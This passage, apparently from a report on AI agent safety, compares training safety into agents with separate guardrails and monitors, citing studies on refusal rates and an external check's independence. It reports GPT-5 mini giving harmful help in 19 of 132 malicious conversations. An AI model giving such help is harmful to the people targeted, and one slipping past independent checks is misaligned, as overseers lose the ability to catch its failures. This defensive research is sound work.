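Developers can train a model only if they can change its weights. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-4o or GPT-5, so they could only add instructions and a tool. A firm that rents its model from a provider usually has the same limitation and depends on whatever safety training the provider has done. TrajSafe only needs to add text to the assistant's context, so it avoids this problem and worked with GPT-5 mini.

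Changing the rules is also slower than with a separate guard. If a hospital decides that nurses may now open the diagnosis database, a trained agent may need new examples and another round of training. Training a small model can take little computing, and Plaut needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor per training configuration. The variation in results is a greater difficulty. In six repeats by Agarwal and colleagues, identical settings produced agents that refused 75% to 94% of harmful tasks, so a developer has to test each new version before relying on it.

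Training safety into an agent avoids running a second model, but it may make the agent itself slower or faster. MOSAIC cut the text that Qwen3 4B produced per turn to about a quarter and increased Qwen2.5's by about half.

The most serious drawback is the loss of an independent check. If training fails to teach the agent that some action is dangerous, the agent's own safety check will probably miss the danger too. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not follow its written check, and that it inherits the biases of the judge that trained it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that an external guardrail limits what an agent can do "whatever the model is disposed to do". A fixed permission on the customer records would still protect them if the coder's training failed.

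Developers can train safety into the agents and also add a separate safety role. Loye and colleagues recommend combining their training with monitoring and human confirmation of important actions. GPT-5 mini, which already had its developer's safety training, gave harmful help in 19 of the 132 malicious conversations, and adding TrajSafe reduced that to one.
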